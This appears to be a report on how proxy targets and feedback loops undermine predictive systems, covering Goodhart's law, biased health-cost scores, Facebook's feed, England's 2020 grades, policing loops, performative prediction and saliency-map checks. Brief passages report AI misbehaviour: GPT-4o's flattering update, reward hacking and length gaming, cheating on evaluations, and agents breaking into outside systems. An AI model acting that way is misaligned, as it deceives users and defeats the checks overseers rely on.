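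### Choosing what to measure

The main objection to relying on tests is that a test may measure the wrong outcome. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis of its first model wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. Predicting which patients a hospital will bill for sepsis is a legitimate task, but it isn't what doctors need.

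Changing the definition changes the results even when the model and the patients stay the same. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three common definitions.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

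Advocates of testing can reply that people can choose outcomes closer to what they want. Epic moved from billing codes to a clinical definition, and a trial can count deaths. If deaths are too rare, a trial can use a substitute supported by evidence. Dutta and colleagues cite research that associates each hour's delay in treating sepsis with 4 per cent higher mortality, so time to antibiotics is a reasonable choice. But a hospital could shorten that time by giving antibiotics to many people who don't need them, so a trial should also measure overtreatment, as the one at MetroHealth did.

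This reply is convincing for sepsis, where almost everyone agrees on what a good result is. It is harder to apply to loans, because a lender can see whether the people it approved repaid, but it doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them anyway.

Babic and colleagues themselves make an exception for scarce resources. If a hospital used predictions of kidney damage to decide who gets a limited number of dialysis machines, they would want a readable model with rules fixed in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A test can show how well the model predicts kidney damage, but not whether the patients with the worst damage should get dialysis first.

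## The case for examining the goal

Before a hospital can test a model that ranks patients for dialysis, someone has to decide what the ranking should measure. If they decide badly, the model will put the wrong patients first, even though it can pass its tests and its explanations can be accurate. Some researchers argue that many harmful systems worked exactly as their developers specified, so they want most of the scrutiny to fall on the choice of target and the people who chose it.

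### Judging a system by its purpose

In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) argues that people can understand a system even if nobody can follow its calculations. An organisation that puts a system into use has judged it fit for some purpose, and outsiders can ask why. Kroll gives the example of online advertising, where it is hard to say why a particular person saw a particular ad. The company still knows what it built the system to do, and maintains it because it is profitable and raises measures such as clicks.

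Kroll wants reviewers to find out who set a system's requirements, which alternatives they considered and why they rejected them. Reviewers should also ask whether a harm would have occurred under every alternative or only under the one the developers chose. They can answer these questions from design documents and interviews, even if the model is a black box. Kroll values testing too, but passing a test against a specification means little if the specification is wrong, as it was when Epic used billing records to define sepsis.

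Kroll admits that, in practice, the people who need design records usually can't get them. Some developers also apply a learning algorithm to whatever data they have without deciding what the result is for. Kroll treats this as malpractice, which seems fair, but reviewers of such a system still have no design rationale to examine.

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, argue that a person can understand every rule in a model and still be unable to say whether the rules are justified. People usually judge this by intuition, as the doctors did when they saw that asthma lowered the predicted risk of death. But machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns nobody expected, and intuition is little help in judging those. Selbst and Barocas therefore also want to know which values and constraints shaped the project, how these affected the model,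 and how people use its outputs.

Selbst and Barocas illustrate this with credit. One lender might train a model to predict default and another to predict profit. Suppose a default costs either lender 500 euros. One applicant has a 95 per cent chance of repaying and would pay 50 euros in interest. Another has an 80 per cent chance, but she has few other options and would pay 250 euros. The expected profit is 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 500 = 22.50 euros on the first loan and 0.8 × 250 − 0.2 × 500 = 100 euros on the second. The model that predicts default ranks the first applicant higher, while the model that predicts profit ranks the second higher, and both may be accurate. Selbst and Barocas consider it predatory to charge vulnerable people more than their risk justifies, and they point out that anyone can make this judgement without looking at the model.

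An organisation can also change a model's purpose after it is built. Chicago's police used a model to list the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime in a given year. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought funding on the premise that it would offer these people more social services, but in the end it only put them under surveillance. COMPAS, which courts now use in bail decisions, began as a way to identify people who would need support after release. A prediction may be good enough to justify offering someone help but not locking them up.

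Selbst and Barocas suggest that organisations publish an impact statement, modelled on the ones American environmental law has required since 1970, or keep records that a court can order them to disclose. Either would give outsiders something to check. But a company that expects its records to end up in court has a reason to write them to defend itself.

### Goodhart's law

Even a sensible measure can stop working once people or programs try to raise it. In the early 1970s, several central banks tried to control inflation by targeting monetary measures that had been closely related to it. In most cases, the relationship broke down (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020, *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*). The economist Charles Goodhart concluded in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Most people know Goodhart's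 law in a later form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

Thomas and Uminsky think Goodhart's law applies especially to machine learning, because training a model means making a measure the target. But a developer can't tell from the law's popular wording how a measure will fail or how badly. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms of failure.

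The simplest is regressional. Suppose a proxy M equals the true value G plus independent noise N, and that both G and N follow bell curves centred on zero. The expected true value of a case with a proxy score of m is

E[G | M = m] = m × σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_N),

where σ²_G and σ²_N are the variances of the true value and the noise. If the variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so cases picked for a proxy score of 3 have an expected true value of 1.5. The other 1.5 is luck. An employer who hires people with a test score of 3 still does better than one who hires at random and gets an average of 0, but the new staff will be only half as good as their scores.

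*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing basketball players by height alone. It calls this the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because the employer can use the formula to lower her expectations. The correction can also change whom she hires. If a second test has a quarter of the noise variance, a candidate who scores 2 on it has an expected true value of 2 × 1/1.25 = 1.6, and is a better choice than someone who scored 3 on the first test. But the correction can't remove the noise, so Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

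The result also depends on how large the rare errors are. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that if the gap between proxy and goal occasionally takes extreme values, optimising the proxy further can become useless or harmful. If true values rarely exceed 3 but errors sometimes reach 50, a score of 50 gives almost no information about the true value, and an organisation that picks only the highest scores will mostly pick cases with large errors.

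Extremal failure occurs when a relationship that holds in the ordinary range stops holding outside it. Suppose the true relationship is G = M − M²/20, but developers have only seen cases with M between 0 and 2. In that range the relationship looks almost like a straight line, with G at 0.95 when M is 1 and at 1.8 when M is 2. If a program pushes M as high as it can, G peaks at 5 when M is 10 and falls back to 0 when M reaches 20. More data from the ordinary range may not help much, because the curvature is barely visible there.

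Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example involving a reward model, a program that developers train to predict how highly people will rate an answer. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to favour length. A chatbot trained to score well on it could then write longer answers that are no better. Lipton's borrowers do something similar when they improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits.

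Adversarial failure involves other people with goals of their own. Thomas and Uminsky describe how some hospitals responded when England's health service set targets for emergency waiting times in the 2000s. They cancelled operations to free up staff for the emergency department, kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and counted them as beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90 per cent of patients within four hours, but in a survey only 69 per cent of patients said they had been seen in that time. An AI agent can also be the adversary, by reward hacking, and reactions to a system in use can feed back into its data.

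These mechanisms have different remedies. An organisation can correct for noise with statistics, and it can guard against extremal failure by not pushing the proxy far beyond the range it has observed. To address a causal failure, it needs to better understand what produces the outcome. Gaming is the hardest to prevent, since people will respond to whatever replaces the old measure.

### Health costs in place of illness

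Some proxies are wrong even before anyone optimizes for them. American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial software to find those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one widely used product. They say the industry applies tools of this kind, of which the product is typical, to about 200 million people a year. The product was meant to find the sickest patients, but its model predicted the cost of patients' care.

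According to lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, the health system automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrolment in the programme, and referred those above the 55th for consideration. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. Among patients rated very high-risk, Black patients had 26.3 per cent more chronic illnesses than White patients, according to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*. Obermeyer and colleagues calculate that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

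The model did its specified job well. Mullainathan reports in *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms* that its cost predictions were equally reliable for both groups. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them at the same level of illness. The formula for regressional failure assumes that errors are independent of everything else, and here they depended on race. If unequal access lowers one group's scores by 1 point in the equal-variance example, a member of that group who scores 3 has an expected true value of (3 + 1)/2 = 2, compared with 1.5 for anyone else with that score.

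The researchers found the problem because they had unusually good access to the scores, the data and objective behind them, and separate records of patients' health, so they could compare the scores with illness instead of cost. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured target is harder to detect than other kinds. This model would have passed an audit that checked only how accurately it predicted cost for each group.

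Obermeyer and colleagues took the findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target that combined cost with the number of active chronic conditions. This is the best evidence for examining the goal, because it shows that the designers could have predicted something closer to illness from the start.

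### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially with friends and family, over material that users passively scrolled past. Facebook said it wanted to make time on the site better for people's well-being. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021, using internal documents from former employee Frances Haugen, that the company also wanted to reverse a fall in comments and other activity.

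The feed's objective was a points score. According to the *Journal*, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30, with adjustments for how close the people were. The formula did not distinguish a good conversation from a quarrel, so on the basic weights, a post that got 10 likes and started an argument with 20 long comments would earn 610 points, compared with 100 for a post that got 100 likes.

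Facebook's researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage to get a response. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. The evidence comes from internal documents and the accounts of people who wanted attention on Facebook, so it can't show how much angrier the change made ordinary users. But the reported mechanism is clear enough, and Facebook's staff took it seriously.

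In 2020 Facebook changed the formula to reduce the influence of predicted comments and shares on some political and health posts, and later that year it cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero. *The Washington Post* reported that users then saw less misinformation and violent material and were just as active as before. If so, Facebook lost very little by removing one of the worst parts of its proxy.

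### England's exam grades in 2020

England's case involved no opaque model. The government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The education secretary directed the exams regulator, Ofqual, to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of previous years. The aim was to give students fair grades that universities could compare with earlier ones.

Teachers submitted a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. For larger classes, Ofqual did not use the teachers' grades. It predicted a spread of grades for each school from the school's recent results, adjusted this for the current students' earlier attainment, and assigned the grades in rank order. If nobody at a school had earned the top grade in recent years, even an outstanding student could miss it. Small classes mostly kept their teachers' grades, which tended to be more generous, and fee-paying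 schools had more small classes.

When students received their A-level results on 13 August, almost 40 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' grades. Students could see the damage immediately, and protests followed. Four days later, the government and Ofqual let each student keep the higher of the awarded grade and the teacher's grade. The share of top A-level grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

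Ofqual published the method, and anyone with some knowledge of statistics could follow it. It largely achieved the stable national distribution that the education secretary had asked for. The mistake was to treat a good forecast of a school's results as a fair judgement of an individual student. Reversing the decision also had a drawback, because the new grades were not comparable with those of earlier years. Without exams, no target could have satisfied everyone, which is a reason to debate the target openly before results day.

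### GPT-4o and flattery

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company wanted the model to be more helpful and to make better use of feedback. Among several changes, it added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. The updated model flattered people, endorsed bad ideas, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the thumbs signal had probably weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. It suspected that the changes together made the model more flattering, so user approval may not have been the only cause.

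The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a limited comparison seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific launch test for flattery and relied on the positive results. The comparison had the same flaw as the objective, since both recorded what users liked in the moment. OpenAI later said it would add tests for flattery and hold back future releases over such problems, even if other measures looked good.

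### Why organisations choose such targets

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the pattern long before these systems existed. In *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975), he observed that universities hope for good teaching but mainly reward research. He blamed, among other things, a fascination with objective criteria and too much attention to behaviour that is easy to see. A department can count publications much more easily than it can tell whether students learned.

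Available data influence models in the same way. Every insured treatment has a price, but nobody routinely records how ill a person is. Chicago Booth notes that cost and need generally rise together, so cost was a reasonable choice on some level. Thomas and Uminsky describe a similar mistake in an attempt to predict strokes. The best predictors included accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, because the data recorded diagnoses, and people who often see doctors get more diagnoses.

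Short deadlines favour proxies that move quickly. Thomas and Uminsky point out that clicks and quarterly earnings are far easier to measure than trust. At the American bank Wells Fargo, managers treated the number of products per customer as a sign of lasting relationships and put staff under intense pressure to raise it. Employees opened 3.5 million deposit and credit card accounts without customers' consent. Kroll adds that fashionable software development methods, which reward frequent releases, encourage developers to avoid thinking hard about the consequences of their requirements.

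Responsibility for the target is often divided too. One company built the health-care model, health systems and insurers bought it, and doctors saw only some of the results. Each could assume that someone else had checked whether cost was a good substitute for illness. When Scientific American asked eight of the largest American health insurers, two major hospitals and the actuaries' professional society about the findings, all declined to comment. In England, the minister set the aim and Ofqual designed the method, while schools had to supply rankings for a calculation they did not control. Kroll's question about who set the requirements is useful because an organisation has to name someone to answer it.

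### Acemoglu on narrow metrics in AI

In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu extends the argument to the newest AI systems. AI companies train their models to score well on measures such as user approval, engagement, completed tasks and benchmark results. Acemoglu thinks this produces "distorted intelligence", in which a model gains a skill but behaves worse in other ways. He blames it for flattery, overconfidence and cheating on evaluations, and for recent cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside computer systems.

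Acemoglu's explanation is that companies keep adjusting the same large model for coding, legal work, mathematics and other tasks. Each new metric may lead the model to overfit, meaning it learns to score well in ways that don't carry over, and adjusting for it may affect everything else the model does. He calls this a suspicion and admits that nobody can be sure, because the models are complex and opaque. The GPT-4o update is consistent with his explanation, since a signal meant to make answers more helpful also made the model encourage anger. But the update is weak evidence for a general theory, because it is a single case and included several changes.

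Acemoglu recommends simpler metrics, which he thinks are harder to game, and AI applications that each serve one field with measures designed for it. A narrow application would limit how far a bad metric can spread, but it would not improve the metric. The health-care model had one task in one field and a very simple target, and it still favoured the wrong patients. Thomas and Uminsky, by contrast, want organisations to use many measures, because it is harder to game several at once.

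### If every target is a proxy

An obvious objection is that examining the goal leads nowhere, because nobody can measure health, learning or well-being directly. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) accepts that the problem is in some forms "unavoidable due to the nature of metrics". Even the improved health-care target counts recorded conditions, so it will miss undiagnosed illnesses, which are more common among people with less access to care.

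However, some proxies are much better than others, and people can often find out which. A single comparison between the health-care model's scores and a separate measure of illness was enough to show that cost was a poor choice. The objection would be stronger if all the available proxies were equally bad, or if organisations usually compared several before choosing one.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend combining several measures with people's own accounts of their experience, and involving the people the system affects. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours as the basis for bonuses with seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring. This is good advice for managers, who can look at seven criteria and use their judgement. It is harder to follow when training a model, because a program that ranks options must combine the measures somehow, usually into a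 single score. Facebook's formula already combined likes, reactions, comments and shares, and the weights it gave them were part of the problem.

Another option is to optimize less aggressively. Thomas and Uminsky cite Jessica Taylor's proposal for a system that chooses at random from a range of good options instead of always taking the one with the highest score. Such a system is less likely to choose an option that scores well only because of an error. However, it loses some performance and needs a range of options that people already know to be safe.

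More simply, an organisation can also choose a measure before launch that should improve if the proxy is good, keep it out of training, and give someone the authority to stop the system if the measure gets worse. For the health-care model, the measure could have been the number of chronic illnesses at each score, broken down by race. For GPT-4o, it could have been the opinion of the testers who thought something was off. This won't catch a harm nobody thought to look for, and the people affected by the system, such as the patients and the students, are often best placed to suggest what to look for.

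## How deployed systems change the conditions they were built for

Even a well-chosen target can lead to unintended effects, because acting on predictions changes what happens next. People respond to the decisions, competitors respond to each other, and an organisation's own actions determine which data it collects. A model that was accurate in testing may become inaccurate, or stay accurate only because it helped cause what it predicted. Monitoring for drift may reveal a fall in accuracy without showing that the model caused it.

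### Two districts with equal crime

Suppose districts A and B each have one crime a day, and police records list 11 past crimes in A and 10 in B. Each day the police send their only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes, and they record only the crime that the patrol sees. The patrol therefore goes to A every day, and A's count rises by one each time. B's count never rises, because nobody is there to record anything. After 100 days the records list 111 crimes in A and 10 in B, although each district had 100 crimes in that time.

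This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data it later learns from or is judged by. The records were a good guide to crime at the start, but the patrols made them unreliable. Testing the system on new records would not reveal the problem, because it predicted every day that the next record would come from A and was right 100 times.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a rule under which the police choose between two districts, A and B, at random each day, with odds in proportion to each district's crime records. If the districts have equal crime, A's share of the records settles at a random value drawn from a Beta(n_A, n_B) distribution, where n_A and n_B are the starting counts. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely. If A starts with 11 and B with 10, A's share ends up between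 about 42 and 63 per cent roughly two times in three, and further data won't correct the imbalance.

Small differences in crime make the loop worse. If a patrol finds crime on 10 per cent of visits to A and 11 per cent of visits to B, the chance that the next record comes from B is

n_B × 0.11 / (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11).

If the areas have equal records, B produces 52.4 per cent of the new ones, which is its true share of the crime. But those new records send more patrols to B, so B then produces more than 52.4 per cent of the next ones. B's share of the new records is always higher than its share of the old ones, so in the long run all the patrols go to B.

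Residents' crime reports limit the feedback loop, because police receive them wherever they patrol. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both reflect the true rates, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives district B about 54 per cent of patrols in this example. The error is small, but this depends on residents of both districts reporting the same share of crimes, which is unlikely where some communities trust the police less.

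### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) looked for these effects in police records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than other areas.

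Lum and Isaac then ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a large predictive policing vendor, on the city's drug crime records for each day of 2011. It would have targeted black people at about twice the rate of white people, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. This result shows the effect of biased records, not of a feedback loop. To study the loop, they assumed that police would find 20 per cent more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added those crimes to the data. The algorithm's predictions for the targeted areas rose further and further above those for the rest of the city.

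Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime and that people don't always use drugs at home. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was useful because health surveys measure it independently of the police. She also pointed out that the simulated loop does not depend on where people use drugs. Both replies are reasonable, but the 20 per cent was an assumption, so the simulation shows how a loop could develop but not how large it would be in practice. Neither study measured patrols or arrests in a city using the software.

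Lum and Isaac also describe a possible feedback loop in a deployed system. Google Flu Trends estimated flu cases from people's searches, and its estimates were too high from 2011 to 2014. Many people blame a change to Google's search suggestions, which had begun to recommend flu-related searches to people who weren't ill.

### Performative prediction

In the policing example, the predictions changed the records but not the crimes. A prediction can also change the outcome itself. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because it thinks she may default, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative, and measure a model by its performative risk:

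PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, and D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when the organisation acts on that model. Z is a case from that distribution, and ℓ is the loss, which measures the model's error on the case. Ordinary training assumes that the distribution stays the same whichever model the organisation uses.

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining, which means choosing the best model for the data that the last one produced:

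θ_{t+1} = argmin over θ of E_{Z∼D(θ_t)} [ ℓ(Z; θ) ].

Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at the normal interest rate, and for each percentage point of predicted risk the bank charges extra interest that raises the default rate by half a point. The first model predicts 10 per cent, and 15 per cent default. The bank retrains the model, which now predicts 15 per cent, and 17.5 per cent default. After the next retraining the default rate is 18.75 per cent, and with further rounds it approaches 20. At 20 per cent, retraining no longer changes the model, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. The prediction then matches the default rate exactly, but the extra interest charged because of that prediction causes half of the defaults.

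Retraining is certain to settle down if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can shift for a given change in the model. γ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss around its minimum, and β limits how fast the loss's gradient changes as the model or the data changes. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal and ε is one half, so the distance halves each time.

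If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points to the default rate, the predictions would go from 10 to 22, 36 and 54 per cent, and keep rising until the bank expected everyone to default. Predictions can also flip back and forth. If an app predicts a traffic jam on a road, drivers may avoid the road and leave it clear. The retrained app then predicts a clear road, so the drivers return and cause a jam. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a simple system of this kind alternates for ever.

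A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose odds depend on the prediction. Suppose it lands heads 70 per cent of the time, plus a quarter of a point for every point by which the predicted chance of heads exceeds 50 per cent. The stable prediction, which matches the coin's actual odds, is about 77 per cent. Predicting 90 per cent gives a lower average squared error, even though the coin then lands heads only 80 per cent of the time. The error falls because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. This makes minimising performative risk a worrying goal for a system that deals with people, since the system could lower its error by making them more predictable. Perdomo and colleagues also show that the stable and lowest-risk models are close together when the data depend only weakly on the model.

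The theory assumes that the same model always produces the same data. This doesn't hold for the two districts, where the outcome depends on records built up over time. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the framework also simplifies by making assumptions about how smoothly people's data change instead of modelling what people want. This makes the framework widely applicable, but a bank can't work out ε from borrowers' motives and has to estimate it from what happens when the model changes.

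In *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead To Error Propagation?*, Fu, Jin and Liu (2023) measured a loop of this kind in the American housing market. The property website Zillow publishes estimates of home values, called Zestimates. The study used updates to the Zestimate algorithm as a natural experiment, because they changed the estimates for reasons unrelated to the homes. Listing and selling outcomes responded significantly to these changes, and the algorithm quickly revised its estimates for a home and comparable ones after a listing or sale. An error in an estimate can therefore influence the prices that later estimates rely on. Whether such errors grow or fade depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond.

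### An advertisement that reached fewer women

The effects of a system can also depend on what other organisations do. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook advertisement in 191 countries for information about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They set it to reach men and women alike, but over 20 per cent more men than women saw it. They then ran similar advertisements in the United States on three other platforms.

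| Platform | Times shown to men | Times shown to women | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 2.53 million | 1.98 million | 0.13% | 0.17% |
| Google | 38,000 | 26,817 | 0.97% | 1.71% |
| Instagram | 9,595 | 1,560 | 0.59% | 0.27% |
| Twitter | 66,243 | 52,363 | not available | not available |

Women on Facebook clicked on the advertisement more than men did, so low click rates do not explain why an algorithm that seeks clicks would show it to fewer women. Women also used Facebook at least as actively as men, and the gap between how many men and women saw the advertisement was not related to measures of women's education, employment or equality in each country.

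Lambrecht and Tucker think the cause was price. Platforms auction each opportunity to show an advertisement, and shops compete for women's attention because women make many household purchases. If a shop bids 25 cents for a click from a woman and 15 cents for one from a man, a careers site that offers 20 cents for either will reach only the man. Supporting evidence includes Facebook's suggested bids, which averaged 45 cents overall and were about 5 cents higher for women. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on its advertisements were also more likely than men who did so to put something in their shopping basket.

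The evidence that fewer women saw the advertisement is strong, but Lambrecht and Tucker call the evidence for the cause "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they could not observe the auctions or the algorithm. On Instagram, men's higher click rate may also have contributed. If price was the cause, publishing the algorithm's code would not have helped a regulator foresee the result, because the code would have shown only a program that keeps advertisers' costs down.

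### Zillow's losses on homes

In 2018 Zillow began buying and reselling homes through Zillow Offers, which made owners quick cash offers. Michigan Public (2021) reported that it bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million that quarter because it had paid more for them than it now expected to get. It announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. Full Stack Economics put the total loss at $881 million (*How Zillow's homebuying scheme lost $881 million*).

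One possible cause is forecast error. Zillow had to predict prices months ahead, and if the market did worse than expected, Zillow would lose money on typical homes as well as unusual ones. Another possible cause is adverse selection, in which the people who accept an offer are disproportionately those for whom it is too generous. Suppose two homes are each worth $300,000, and Zillow offers $315,000 for one and $285,000 for the other. Its valuations are right on average, but owners who know what their homes are worth accept only the first offer, and Zillow overpays by $15,000. This resembles the regressional form of Goodhart's law, except that the sellers do the selecting.

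Zillow itself blamed forecast error. Chief executive Rich Barton said that the unpredictability of home prices "far exceeds what we anticipated", and ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* adds that Zillow found it too hard to forecast more than six months ahead. The write-down is documented, but it doesn't establish the cause, because Zillow would have overpaid under either explanation.

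The evidence for adverse selection is less direct. Before the collapse, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues argued in *Why Is Intermediating Houses So Difficult?* (2020) that fast algorithmic offers can miss features of a home and so attract the wrong sellers. According to Columbia Business School, their model implies that a valuation error just above 5 per cent of a home's value can make such a business collapse. But Stanford's business school reports that their data covered 2013 to 2018, so they couldn't measure what went wrong with the purchases of 2021.

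The column *Free exchange* reports that Barton told shareholders that more owners than expected had accepted Zillow's offers. It also cites a former employee's claim that Zillow wanted about 50 per cent to accept and that up to 74 per cent had done so in recent months. This fits adverse selection, but more owners would also accept if Zillow's forecasts were too high for every home. Separating the causes would require comparing Zillow's errors on the homes it bought with its errors on homes whose owners turned it down. Both causes probably contributed, but the public figures don't show how much of the loss came from each.

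### Remedies and their results

For policing, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding crime records from each area in proportion to its share of patrols. If 90 per cent of patrols go to area A and the rest go to area B, a program discards 90 per cent of the records of crimes that patrols find in A and 10 per cent of those from B. If p is the share of patrols that go to A, and λ_A and λ_B are the rates at which patrols find crime in each area, the chance of adding a record is p × λ_A × (1 − p) for A and (1 − p) × λ_B × p for B. Both chances include p × (1 − p), which cancels out in their ratio, so new records reflect the crime rates.

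Ensign and colleagues tested the filter by simulating a year of PredPol's predictions for pairs of Oakland districts 300 times. Without the filter, the predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle at the correct ratio. With it, they stayed around the correct ratio but were still noisy. A police force could use the filter without changing the software, but it works only if every district gets some patrols. Under the rule that always sends the patrol to A, the filter would discard every new record and leave the counts at 11 and 10. The filter also assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it may fail otherwise.

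Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance in who saw their advertisement by running separate campaigns for men and women, each with its own budget. Facebook rejected the campaigns because its rules, which refer to American anti-discrimination law, don't let job-related advertisements exclude either sex, even when the aim is to reach both equally. Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms offer an option to distribute an advertisement evenly across groups, but they could not test this.

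To fix the problem, Zillow stopped buying homes. Columbia Business School suggests that the business works best for newer, standardised homes in markets where many similar ones sell, because these are easier to value. Thorough inspections should also make a company overpay less often, but Zhang, Lu and Gui point out in *iBuyer vs Agent* that sellers come for the speed, which leaves no time to inspect thoroughly. A company that inspects every home carefully will therefore lose some of these sellers.

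## Do explanations report what the model does?

To find out whether a model is causing side effects like these, an organisation must know how the model responds to its inputs. If the model is opaque, the organisation usually has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, so it matters whether such explanations are faithful. Defenders of these explanations expect them to be simplified but still good enough to predict how the output would change with the inputs. Rudin expects them to be wrong in some cases, with nothing to show which ones. A refused applicant can't base a challenge on reasons that played no part in the decision, and after the Dun & Bradstreet judgment such reasons may not satisfy European law either. Faithfulness matters less to advocates of testing results or examining the goal, because their approaches don't depend on explanations.

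### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

Nobody knows the correct heat map for a photograph, but a heat map that explains what a network has learned should change when that learning is erased. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the new heat maps with the original. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its heat maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

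Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights the regions that a late layer of the network responds to. Guided backpropagation, which works like the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Its maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and for a network trained on shuffled labels, it still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using any model or training data. People probably trusted the method because the outlines of a bird look like a sensible reason for the answer "bird".

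The bird was still visible in the integrated gradients maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. The shape stays visible because black pixels always get zero when the baseline is black, so in a picture of a white digit on black, the digit shows through even if the network has learned nothing. Someone judging the maps by eye could easily mistake them for real explanations.

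These tests are good evidence because they don't require anyone to know the correct attribution, but they can only show that a method is bad. Sarpong and Commey note that a method can pass both and still be useless for a particular task, and that the results apply to a particular implementation, network and dataset.

### Six methods, one prediction

Methods that explain the same prediction should roughly agree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested this for LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods, using eight models and four datasets. Data scientists, many of whom had seen such conflicts in their own work, told them which differences count as disagreement, such as different top features, a different feature order or opposite signs.

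How much the methods disagreed depended heavily on the data. For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. For news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and Kernel SHAP, but 0.001, or close to none, between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad.

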